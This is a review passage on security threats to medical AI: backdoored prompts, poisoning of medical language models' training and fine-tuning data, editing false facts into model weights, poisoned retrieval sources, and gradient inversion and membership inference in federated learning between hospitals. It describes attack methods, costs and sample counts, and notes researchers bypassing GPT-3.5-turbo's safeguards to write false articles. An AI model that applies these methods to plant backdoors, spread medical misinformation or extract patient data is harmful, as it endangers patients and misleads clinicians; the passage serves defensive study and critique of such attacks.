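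Khan and colleagues designed a more specific repair for backdoored prompts. They train a new prompt on a small set of trusted images, using an objective that favors class descriptions unlike those from the suspect prompt. For MedCLIP on COVID-19 X-rays, this reduced attack success from 99.6% to 5.1% and slightly improved clean accuracy. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, however, attack success after the repair ranged from 5.1% to 66.6%. Compressing or blurring the images was usually less effective.

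Some of the remaining successful attacks may not depend on the backdoor. The trigger includes noise of up to eight grey levels that Hanif and colleagues' method optimises against the model, so it may also act as a universal adversarial perturbation, which can fool even a model trained on clean data. Replacing the prompt would not remove that weakness, because the image network stays the same. A hospital with enough trusted images to repair a suspect prompt could also discard it and train its own, so the repair is worth the extra trouble only if it stops more attacks than a new prompt would.

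## Poisoned training data in medical language models

A large language model learns mostly from unlabelled text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the open web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). An attacker at this stage has no labels to flip and only needs to publish false text where developers are likely to collect it.

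### False claims on the open web

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. In their supplement, they sort the Pile's 22 parts by how easily someone could have added false text when the collection was made. They class seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl (a copy of much of the web), GitHub and YouTube subtitles. Most mentions of medical terms come from the biomedical papers and abstracts in PubMed, which they class as stable, but a significant number come from Common Crawl.

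Alber and colleagues class Wikipedia as "stable" because its editors police it, though they note that someone could time a false edit to coincide with the copying of the site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, another common training collection.

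*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls expert screening of large training datasets impractical and prohibitively expensive. Automatic filters often look for offensive words, so they can miss a false medical article that recommends the wrong treatment in sober language.

### An experiment with 0.001% of the text

Alber and colleagues chose terms from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, attacked some of them and kept the rest as controls. They ran a separate experiment on vaccines. They easily bypassed GPT-3.5-turbo's safeguards and used it to write the false articles. They generated 5,000 articles for each attacked term, averaging 600 tokens each, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

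They then trained language models from scratch on the Pile with the false articles mixed in. They trained six 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens each, of which 0.5% or 1.0% were false. A set of 50,000 articles is too small to supply that many false tokens, so the training data must have repeated each article about five times at the lower rate and ten times at the higher. They trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens with a much smaller share of false text, down to 0.001%. That is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,750 articles, which would have cost less than $4 to write.

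To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a medical term followed by "treatment", and let it continue. Reviewers judged whether hundreds of these passages from poisoned and clean models were harmful. Several of the vaccine prompts asked about dangers or side effects, which probably elicits more harmful text than an ordinary question would. The comparison is fair because the clean model received the same prompts.

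Alber and colleagues found a significant increase in harm when as little as 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, harmful completions rose by 4.8% at this level. Neither figure measures the share of patients who would get bad advice. If a clean model gave 10 harmful completions in 100, an increase of 4.8 percentage points would bring the number to about 15, while a relative increase of 4.8% would leave it below 11.

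Alber and colleagues also skipped the hardest part of a real attack by putting the articles straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get 1,750 web pages collected and past whatever filters the developer uses.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual tests. Two measured general language ability, and the others were sets of medical questions, such as MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams.

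Medical benchmarks can miss poisoned training data partly because an attack on a few terms affects few questions. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in English. If one in a hundred concerned a poisoned term, and the model got all of those wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point. Chance alone moves a score on a test of this length by about 1.3 points. Small models probably also score little above guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall. A test aimed at the attacked terms would be much more likely to detect the attack, but a hospital doesn't know which terms to test.

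### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what the model writes instead of what it has read. Their screen uses a knowledge graph, which stores medical facts as triplets such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the model's answer and rewrites its medical claims as triplets.
2. A smaller language model, trained on PubMed searches, finds the concepts and relationship in the graph that best match each triplet. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma".
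3. The software checks whether the graph contains the matched triplet. If it doesn't, the claim counts as potentially harmful.
4. For a negative claim, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the software reverses the verdict.

The graph, called BIOS, held 416,302 triplets about 21,706 concepts. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught (recall, $R$) with the share of flagged passages that really are harmful (precision, $P$):

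$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These figures make the screen look more effective than it is. The supplement also reports a precision of 80.3% and an accuracy of 78.1%. These numbers are consistent with each other only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful. Out of 1,000 passages, the screen would then catch about 657 of the 715 harmful ones, but it would also flag about 161 of the 285 harmless ones, or 56%. A program that flagged every passage would have an F1 score of about 83%.

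Most answers in a hospital would presumably be harmless. If 50 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the same screen would catch 46 of them but also flag about 536 of the 950 harmless ones, so about one in 13 flagged answers would be harmful.

The matching was 99.4% accurate when Alber and colleagues tested it on true statements taken directly from the graph and false ones made by shuffling them. Real text is harder to screen because GPT-4 may misread a claim or the graph may lack a true one. They also tried the UMLS, a large American medical vocabulary, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships they tested. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

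A triplet also leaves out much of what makes advice safe. "Aspirin may treat fever" can be true in general but dangerous for a child with chickenpox, and advice that names the right drug can still give the wrong dose. The graph would also lack new drugs until someone updated it, so the screen would flag correct advice about them.

Three simpler remedies did not significantly reduce harm: telling the model to follow the evidence, giving it a relevant PubMed abstract, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. These results are weak evidence against the remedies. The first two were tested on the model with 0.001% poisoned training data, where the increase in harm was so small that even eliminating it would have been hard to detect. The models also had not been trained to follow instructions, so the instruction to follow the evidence was only more text for them to continue.

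### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Most hospitals will not pretrain a language model, but they may fine-tune one or download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. Yang and colleagues, whose malicious prompts made models advise against the COVID-19 vaccine, also used those prompts to produce bad training answers. They fine-tuned one version of each model on good answers for 1,000 patient notes and another on bad answers. The table compares the two versions on 200 other patients. The dangerous combination in the table is ibuprofen and warfarin, a blood thinner, which together can cause serious bleeding.

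| Model | Vaccine recommended: clean → poisoned | Dangerous drugs recommended: clean → poisoned | CT ordered: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1% → 77% | 58% → 89% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20% | 0.5% → 60% | 75% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 13% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 74% → 97% |
| Llama-2 70B | 87% → 2.5% | 1% → 81% | 40% → 81% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 89% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74% | 63% → 87% |

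PMC-Llama had resisted the malicious prompts because it followed instructions badly. Fine-tuning removed that protection, and the model's rate of dangerous drug recommendations was 74%, compared with 11% under the prompt attack.

Yang and colleagues report that poisoning hardly affected GPT-4o's scores on three medical benchmarks, which is true of most of the nine comparisons but not all. The version trained to oppose vaccines scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, a gap well beyond the margin of error. A buyer would still struggle to use such a gap to detect poisoning, because they have no clean counterpart for comparison.

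However, these models had no hidden trigger. They gave bad advice when asked the ordinary question, so a hospital that asked about the vaccine for 20 patients would have noticed at once. This is a good reason to test a model on the task it will perform instead of relying on exam scores. An attacker could get a model past such a test by adding a trigger, as in an image backdoor, so that the bad advice appeared only for certain patients.

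Poisoned fine-tuning also produced larger changes to Llama-3.3's parameters than clean fine-tuning, a possible sign of tampering. Shrinking the largest changes cut the attack's success rate on unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72%, but helped less with other tasks. Rewording the question before passing it to the model lowered the average success rate by 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama-3.3. When the attacker had also used reworded questions in training, the reduction shrank to 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3.

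### Rewriting a single fact

An attacker with the model's parameters can skip the training data and edit what the model has learned. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this by changing one layer of the network, which contains about 1.1% of the parameters. (Han and Nebelung also led the study of adversarial training with dual batch normalisation.)

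Part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. The subject of a sentence, such as "insulin", produces a list of numbers $k$, called the key. Multiplying the key by a matrix $W$ of parameters gives another list, the value, which helps to determine what the model writes next. The attacker first searches for a value $v_{\text{adv}}$ that makes the model complete "insulin treats" with "hypoglycemia", the opposite of the truth. The edited matrix is then

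$$W^* = W + \frac{(v_{\text{adv}} - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W^*$ by $k$ gives exactly $v_{\text{adv}}$, so the false fact replaces the true one. The matrix $C$ describes how keys usually vary and steers the change away from directions that other facts use. When $C$ has no effect, a key at right angles to $k$ produces the same value as before.

Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical facts by editing them into language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. A doctor checked 50 of the test entries and found 47 fully consistent with the intended false statement. After the edits, the false completion became much more likely and the correct one less likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. A model edited to link nitroprusside, a blood pressure drug, with high blood sugar also described it as a diabetes treatment in other contexts. The model's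 perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, did not change.

In another test, Llama-3 8B changed its answers to 36.0% of medical licensing questions after the researchers edited related false statements into the model. This figure overstates the loss of accuracy, because some of the original answers may have been wrong. Han and colleagues also conclude that editing works better than data poisoning, but they compared it with fine-tuning one layer on the false statement itself, which is quite different from an attack using thousands of articles.

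An edited model can spread through ordinary sharing. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, describes PoisonGPT, a version of the open model GPT-J that its makers edited in a similar way and put on Hugging Face as a demonstration. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a hash, a short code computed from the model's parameters, with one published by the original developer. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so this would detect a tampered copy. However, legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, and the check doesn't help if the developer's original model was already poisoned.

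### The number or the share of poisoned samples

Larger training sets are harder to poison if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of samples is enough. Souly and colleagues tested which is true by pretraining 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

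Each false document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned samples largely determined the attack's success even when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours and didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually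 weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The number of poisoned examples probably matters here partly because the trigger never appears in clean text. However much clean text the developer adds, every example of what follows the trigger still comes from the attacker. A false claim about vaccines, by contrast, competes with true claims about vaccines in the training data. Yang and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since the good and bad answers were replies to the same question. They varied the poisoned share within a fixed set of 1,000 notes, and the bad advice increased with the share, levelling off at around 75% for CT scans and X-rays. Because the total never changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of number from that of share.

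The effect of false claims without a trigger therefore probably depends on their share of the text about that subject, not their share of the whole collection. If so, a rare drug name should be easier to poison than depression or stroke, which are among the most common medical terms in the Pile. Even if the share of the whole collection did matter, writing enough articles would be affordable, and the hard part would be getting them into the collection. Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is about 33,000 articles of the length Alber and colleagues used, which would cost less than $70 to write at their rate.

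### Does the result extend to all medical AI?

Abtahi and colleagues go much further than Souly and colleagues, writing that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, including models that read scans, whatever the size of the dataset. They support this with Souly and colleagues' study and four older ones whose titles don't mention medicine: *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, *BadNets* and *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. For scheduling software, they cite *SleeperNets*, a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning. The table shows the main study they cite for each medical use they name, along with the test conditions they list.

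| Medical use | Samples claimed | Study cited | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500 | *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | Standard language datasets |
| Clinical decision support | 100–250 | *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* | Synthetic feedback |
| Radiology and pathology, convolutional networks | 100–500 | *BadNets* | General image collections, some medical images |
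| Medical imaging, vision transformers | 200–400 | *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* | General image benchmarks |
| Language models trained across institutions | 250 | *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | Simulated network |
| Scheduling | 150–300 | *SleeperNets* | Simulated environment |

Only one row includes any medical data, and it doesn't separate the medical results from the others. The goals also differ from medical ones, such as changing a diagnosis. Souly and colleagues describe the instruction-tuning study as an attack on the T5 model that made chosen words and phrases seem negative. The study cited for vision transformers dates from 2018, before researchers introduced that architecture.

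Abtahi and colleagues' radiology scenario, in which 250 doctored images in a million make a model miss pneumonia in one group of patients, poses the biggest difficulty. If group membership is the only trigger, it is also present in clean, correctly labelled images. Suppose 100,000 of the images come from the group and 5,000 of those show pneumonia. Adding 250 pneumonia images labelled "healthy" would lower a typical pneumonia score only from 0.9 to about 0.86, because the 5,000 correct examples outweigh them. An artificial mark on the doctored images could avoid this problem, but the attacker would then have to put the same mark on later patients' scans.

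A fixed number of poisoned samples may well be enough to implant an artificial trigger in a medical imaging model, regardless of the size of the training set. A straightforward test would be to plant the same 250 images in collections of 10,000 and a million X-rays and compare the results. Until someone does this, a range of 100 to 500 samples is a reasonable assumption for planning a defence, but it hasn't been measured in medical AI.

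### Poisoned retrieval sources

Many medical systems give the model information beyond what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Hospitals can use retrieval to keep answers in line with current guidelines. Han and colleagues list it among the remedies for misinformation, but warn that outdated or biased documents can influence the answers.

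An attacker could exploit retrieval by adding a false document to the collection being searched. The software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, then picks the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. The false document has to rank near the top for the chosen question, but it doesn't have to outweigh a whole training set. In Alber and colleagues' test of retrieval, the software searched 23,474,386 PubMed abstracts and used only the closest one for each prompt, so a false abstract ranked first would have been the only evidence the model received. The whole test drew on nine different abstracts.

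Unlike a prompt injection, a false document in the database a model searches needs no hidden instructions, because the model may repeat the document's claim. How easily an attacker could place one depends on the database. PubMed is hard to write to, but many staff may be able to add files to a shared folder of local guidelines. A poisoned database is easier to repair than a poisoned model because the hospital can delete the document without retraining anything. To find it, staff would need to know which documents the system used for each answer, which is easier if the system cites its sources.

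## Federated training between hospitals and what the shared updates reveal

Many diseases are too rare for one hospital to train a good model on its own cases. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, affects about 3 people in 100,000 each year, and anal cancer makes up about 0.3% of all cancers. A model trained at one hospital also tends to do worse at others, where the patients and scanners differ. Training on more cases from more hospitals would help with both problems.

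Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, list several obstacles to copying everyone's records into one collection, including patient privacy, data ownership, intellectual property, limits on storage and networks, and privacy laws that differ between countries. Federated learning avoids the copying. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, compares it to medical journals, in which doctors publish what they have learned from their patients without identifying details. The comparison is a little too favourable, because a journal article contains a few results that its authors chose and reviewers read, whereas a model update can contain millions of numbers that nobody reads.

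### One round of training

The standard method is federated averaging, which works in rounds:

1. The server sends the current global model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own images, for example by going through all of them once.
3. Each hospital sends back its model update, here the change in every parameter.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals with more images, and adds the result to the global model.

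In symbols,

$$W^{t+1} = W^t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta W_k^t$$

where $W^t$ is the global model in round $t$, $\Delta W_k^t$ is the update from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is that hospital's number of images and $n$ is the total.

Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, so their updates count 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One parameter starts the round at 0.500. Local training changes it by +0.10 at the largest hospital, −0.05 at the middle one and +0.20 at the smallest. The server adds

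$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times (-0.05) + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.065$$

and the parameter becomes 0.565. The smallest hospital wanted the biggest change but had little influence on the result. If it were a children's hospital, the global model might fit its patients badly.

If each hospital took a single training step using all its images, the combined result would be identical to one step on the pooled collection, because the average gradient over all 10,000 images is the weighted average of the three hospitals' gradients. Hospitals usually take many steps before sending anything, to reduce communication. Each hospital's model then drifts towards its own patients, so the combined result only approximates pooled training.

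The rounds can also be slow because the server has to wait for the slowest hospital. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* describes a melanoma study in which experiments took several days because the slides were so large and the sites' computers were so unequal.

### What federations have achieved

The table compares three real collaborations. EXAM predicts how much oxygen a patient with suspected COVID-19 will need, from a chest X-ray and 19 items in the patient's record. The glioblastoma model outlines tumours on MRI. The anal cancer models predict survival and whether the disease returns after treatment.

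| Federation | Training sites | Patients or cases | Measure | Comparison model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 20 | 16,148 | AUROC at the site that trained the local model | 0.795 | 0.920 |
| | | | AUROC across all sites | 0.667 | 0.920 |
| Glioblastoma | 71 | 6,314 | Dice score, tumour core | 0.62 | about 0.82 |
| Anal cancer | 14 | 1,428 | C-index, survival | 0.60 | 0.72 |
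| | | | C-index, local control | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| | | | C-index, no distant spread | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The EXAM study compares its federated model with the sites' own models, the glioblastoma study with a public model that existed before the federation, and the anal cancer study with a model from a single centre.

Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained EXAM with hospitals on four continents. The EXAM figures in the table are for oxygen needs after 24 hours. The model also did well at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training, where its average AUROC was 0.944. This was a fairly easy test, because five of the training sites were in the Boston area.

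The study's supplement shows that the sites contributed between 24 and 2,994 cases each, and the five largest supplied 70% of the total. The average AUROC seems to count every site equally. Nobody would expect a neural network trained on about 20 patients to work, so part of the average gain comes from comparing EXAM with models that no hospital would have used.

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) covers 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Substantial gains from federated training were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Federated training raised AUROC by an average of 0.060 for a neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simple method that needs less data.

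For a large hospital, the main benefit of federated training may be a model that also works at other hospitals. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compared models for predicting a long stay in intensive care at two University of Florida centres. The Gainesville model had an AUROC of 0.90 in Gainesville and 0.82 in Jacksonville, while the Jacksonville model had 0.89 in Jacksonville and 0.79 in Gainesville. The federated model reached 0.90 in Gainesville and 0.87 in Jacksonville. It did better at each site than the model trained at the other, but Jacksonville's own model was still slightly better there.

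The glioblastoma federation had 71 sites on six continents. Its best-known result is a 33% improvement in outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target, compared with the public model from which training started. That model was trained on data from only 231 patients, so the improvement shows the value of more data but is little help in deciding whether a hospital should join a federation or train alone.

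In a more relevant comparison by Pati and colleagues, the four largest sites each trained a model on their own patients, starting from the same public model, and the researchers combined the four into an ensemble. On 154 patients from sites that had not taken part in training, the federated model was not significantly better than this ensemble. Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration, but sharing four finished models is also collaboration, and much simpler than federated training. The federated model also did not improve significantly when its training data grew from 2,471 patients at 35 sites to 6,314 at 71.

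One site's tumour outlines were badly drawn, but the organisers could not open its files to check because each site kept its own data. They found subtle problems of this kind only after training, by looking for sites where the model scored unusually low.

Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) give a detailed account of a federation for anal cancer in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*. They published the protocol and analysis plan in advance, trained the models at 14 centres in Europe and Australia, and tested them on 277 patients at two others. They believe keeping the data local helped its quality, because staff at each centre could look up any patient whose record seemed wrong. Their data was a short list of routine facts, which is easier to check than the hand-drawn outlines in the glioblastoma federation.

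These models are Cox regressions, which estimate how strongly factors such as age and tumour size affect the risk of an event over time. The c-index in the table is the probability that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who has the event sooner. The comparison model used 210 patients from one centre, and a model from a different centre might have done better or worse. The test patients had only 30 distant metastases between them, so the large gain on that outcome, from 0.62 to 0.79, is uncertain.

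With a standard approximation, federated Cox regression is mathematically equivalent to fitting the same model to pooled data. For other models, researchers have to measure how closely federated and pooled results match. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, a review that combined earlier results, found an average AUROC of 0.81 for federated models and 0.82 for models trained on pooled data.

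None of these three collaborations measured whether doctors' use of the model helped patients. The EXAM sites received the model for further testing before any regulatory approval. Many other studies are further from clinical use. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reviewed 22 studies, of which nine used real data from several sites and eight relied mainly on simulated federations, in which researchers split a dataset to imitate separate hospitals.

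Larger networks are now starting up. Dana-Farber, a cancer centre in Boston, describes a shared platform with eight research projects and data on more than a million patients. The US National Cancer Institute is funding four centres to adapt MedGemma, a medical AI model, to match patients to clinical trials, according to NCI's *federated learning* (2026). A researcher quoted by Fred Hutch is encouraged by its platform but cautious after seeing many approaches fail over the past 15 years.

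### How a layer can give away an image

A model update is a product of the training images, and in the simplest case anyone who receives it can calculate the image exactly. Take one unit of a linear layer, with a weight $w_j$ for each pixel $x_j$. Its output $z$ is the weighted sum of the pixels plus a number $b$, the bias. Raising the bias by a tiny amount raises $z$ by the same amount, while raising $w_j$ by that amount raises $z$ by $x_j$ times as much. The gradients of the loss are therefore

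$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,x_j$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x_j$, as long as the bias gradient is not zero. Suppose a hospital trains on a single three-pixel image and sends a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25. The pixels are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This calculation does not require the patient's diagnosis or the size of the training step. If the hospital sends its changed parameters after one step instead, all four gradients have been multiplied by the same number, which cancels out in the division.

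A second image in the batch blurs the result. If its pixels are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and its bias gradient is 0.1, the same division gives 0.27, 0.70 and 0.43, a mixture of the two images. The mixture is much closer to the first image because the model made a larger error on that image. The model tends to get unusual patients wrong, so their images may stand out even in a batch.

### Searching for images that fit the update

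Most networks for medical images begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the image. Their gradients add up contributions from every position, so a simple division no longer works. Gradient inversion instead searches for images that would have produced the same update. The attacker:

1. takes the global model that the hospital started from and the update that it sent back;
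2. starts with a guess, such as an average chest X-ray;
3. calculates the update that this guess would have caused;
4. alters the guess to bring the two updates closer together, and repeats the last two steps many times.

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, write the search as

$$\min_{\hat x,\,\hat y}\; \sum_l \big\|\nabla_{W^{(l)}}\,\ell(f_W(\hat x),\hat y) - g^{(l)}\big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BN}}(\hat x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(\hat x)$$

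Here $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the guessed image and label, and $g^{(l)}$ is the gradient that the attacker infers from the update for layer $l$. The last term penalizes images that are too noisy to be real. As in an adversarial attack, the attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the pixels, but the aim is to match a gradient rather than cause an error.

The middle term uses the network's batch-normalisation layers. Besides rescaling the features in each batch, these layers keep running averages of them, which many hospitals would send to the server with the rest of the model. In the study by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, each training step moves a running average a tenth of the way towards the current batch:

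$$\bar\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\bar\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

Suppose a batch normalization layer updates a feature's running average by combining 90% of the old value with 10% of the feature's average in the current batch. If the running average goes from 2.00 to 2.05 in one step, the batch average must have been (2.05 − 0.9 × 2.00)/0.1 = 2.5. When the batch contains one image, the server can calculate this average for a single patient's scan, and can do the same for every feature in every batch normalization layer. If the hospital takes several steps before sharing its update, the server can calculate only a weighted mixture of the batch averages.

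### A test on X-rays and retinal photographs

Hatamizadeh and colleagues simulated a federation of nine hospitals to find out when the search succeeds. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 images each and processed them in batches of four or eight. The ninth had only one image. All nine trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on everyday photographs, for 100 rounds. The researchers ran the experiment once with chest X-rays and once with retinal photographs, and attacked each hospital's updates separately.

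The attack clearly recovered the ninth hospital's image. To judge the others, the researchers compared each reconstruction with the real training images and checked whether it resembled any of them more closely than the attacker's starting guess did. On this measure, no hospital with more than one image leaked data. A few individual reconstructions scored higher, but the researchers found nothing in them that would identify a patient.

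They also changed one condition at a time:

- **Batch size.** With a single training step, larger batches made the reconstruction worse.
- **Local steps.** With one image per batch, more steps before sending the update also made it worse, partly because the attacker could no longer work out the batch-normalisation averages accurately.
- **Batch-normalisation averages.** An older attack, which assumed that these averages stayed fixed during training, failed even on the hospital with one image. The new attack needed the averages too, and failed if the hospital kept them back.
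- **Stage of training.** Updates from round 90 gave clearer pictures than early ones. For hospitals with many images, these pictures began to look like real chest X-rays, but none matched a patient in the training data.

Withholding the averages seems like an easy defence, but it would leave each hospital with its own version of those layers. The federation would then have no common model to give to a hospital that had not taken part.

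Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably exaggerated the danger. Their criticism is fair for studies that kept batch-normalisation averages fixed, which hospitals rarely do in training. But all of the researchers worked for NVIDIA, which makes federated learning software and organised the EXAM study. Their conclusion is also broader than the evidence, because they tested one network design, did not try attacks that use generative models, and showed only that their own search failed. A better search might succeed on the same updates.

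*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) also found that attacks become much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the batch-normalisation averages or the labels. But it reports that a batch of fewer than 32 images is not safe against the strongest attack, even with some weak defences in place. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found no recognisable leak from batches of eight, including from a hospital that took only one step per round. The two studies used different attacks and different kinds of image, so neither establishes a batch size that a hospital could rely on.

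### A server that breaks the rules

These results assume an honest-but-curious server, which combines the updates correctly while someone with access to it, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder, tries to reconstruct the data. A malicious server can do more, because it also chooses the parameters it sends to the hospitals.

Suppose the server sends a model with an extra layer at the start. Every unit in this layer measures the overall brightness of the image, but each switches on only above its own threshold. A hospital trains on three X-rays with brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the units have thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The unit at 0.2 responds to all three X-rays, while the unit at 0.4 responds only to the two brighter ones. If the server has given all the units the same influence on the rest of the network, an image contributes the same gradient to every unit it switches on.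 The server can then subtract the second unit's gradients from the first's, which leaves only the darkest X-ray's contribution, and divide the remaining weight gradients by the remaining bias gradient to recover that X-ray's pixels exactly.

A larger batch does not prevent this, since the server can add more units with closer thresholds. Taking many local steps does help, because the parameters change after each step and the contributions no longer cancel exactly. The hospital could also detect the extra layer by comparing the model with the agreed design, although a server might hide a similar attack in the parameters of an ordinary layer. Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not test a malicious server, so their results are not evidence of safety against one.

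A hospital in the federation is less able than the server to reconstruct another hospital's training data. It sees only the global model after each round, so it would have to work from an average of all the other hospitals' updates.

### Was this patient in the training data?

An attacker may learn a patient's diagnosis without reconstructing a scan. In membership inference, the attacker already has a patient's record and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. At six of EXAM's 20 sites, every patient in the data had tested positive for COVID-19, according to the study's supplement. Anyone who learned that a patient was in one of those sites' training data would also learn the test result.

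The usual method relies on models fitting their training examples slightly better than new ones. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis a score of 0.98 for a patient it was trained on and 0.85 for a similar patient who was not in the training data. The losses are 0.02 and 0.16. An attacker who guesses that the model was trained on a patient whenever the loss is below 0.1 would be right about both.

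Real patients overlap much more than this. If a model were trained on 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients, a threshold that flags 80% of members and 60% of everyone else would flag 800 members and 59,400 other people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be members. A stricter threshold that flags only 5% of members and 0.01% of the others would flag 50 members and about 10 other people, so five out of six would be members. A model can therefore look safe on average even when an attacker can identify a small number of patients with high confidence. Studies of medical models should report how many members an attacker can identify at a very low false-positive rate.

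Hatamizadeh and colleagues present one of their results as membership inference, but it measures how well gradient inversion works. For each image reconstructed from an update, they found the most similar real image in the whole federation and counted a match if it came from the hospital under attack. The hospital with one image had a perfect score, based on that single image, and the other hospitals scored much lower. The result doesn't show how often someone who already had a patient's scan could tell whether the model had been trained on it.

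Simple models are less vulnerable to this kind of attack. The anal cancer models had average c-indices of 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69 on the centres used for training, and 0.67, 0.69 and 0.66 when the researchers left out each centre in turn and tested on it. Given these small differences, the models evidently did not memorise much about their patients. However, Theophanous and colleagues did not test membership inference, and a small average difference doesn't protect a patient who had an unusual treatment.

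Only 15 of the 1,428 patients in that study received cisplatin chemotherapy, and the models include a separate coefficient for its effect. If a centre had treated one of these patients, the coefficient it sent to the server would depend heavily on whether that person had died. Someone who knew which patient this was might be able to infer the outcome, even though no patient record had left the hospital. Secure aggregation would hide that centre's contribution in the sum of all the updates, and differential privacy would limit how much any one patient could change it.

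## Secure aggregation and differential privacy in medical training

The server needs only the sum of the hospitals' updates to improve the shared model. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum while hiding the individual updates. Each hospital adds random numbers, called masks, to its update before sending it, and the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

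In the federated averaging example, the three hospitals' weighted changes to one parameter were +0.060, −0.015 and +0.020, or 60, −15 and 20 in thousandths. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 999, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All results wrap round at 1,000, so 1,307 becomes 307 and −150 becomes 850.

| Hospital | Weighted change | Masks | Number sent |
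|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +412 (with B), +835 (with C) | 307 |
| B | −15 | −412 (with A), +277 (with C) | 850 |
| C | 20 | −835 (with A), −277 (with B) | 908 |
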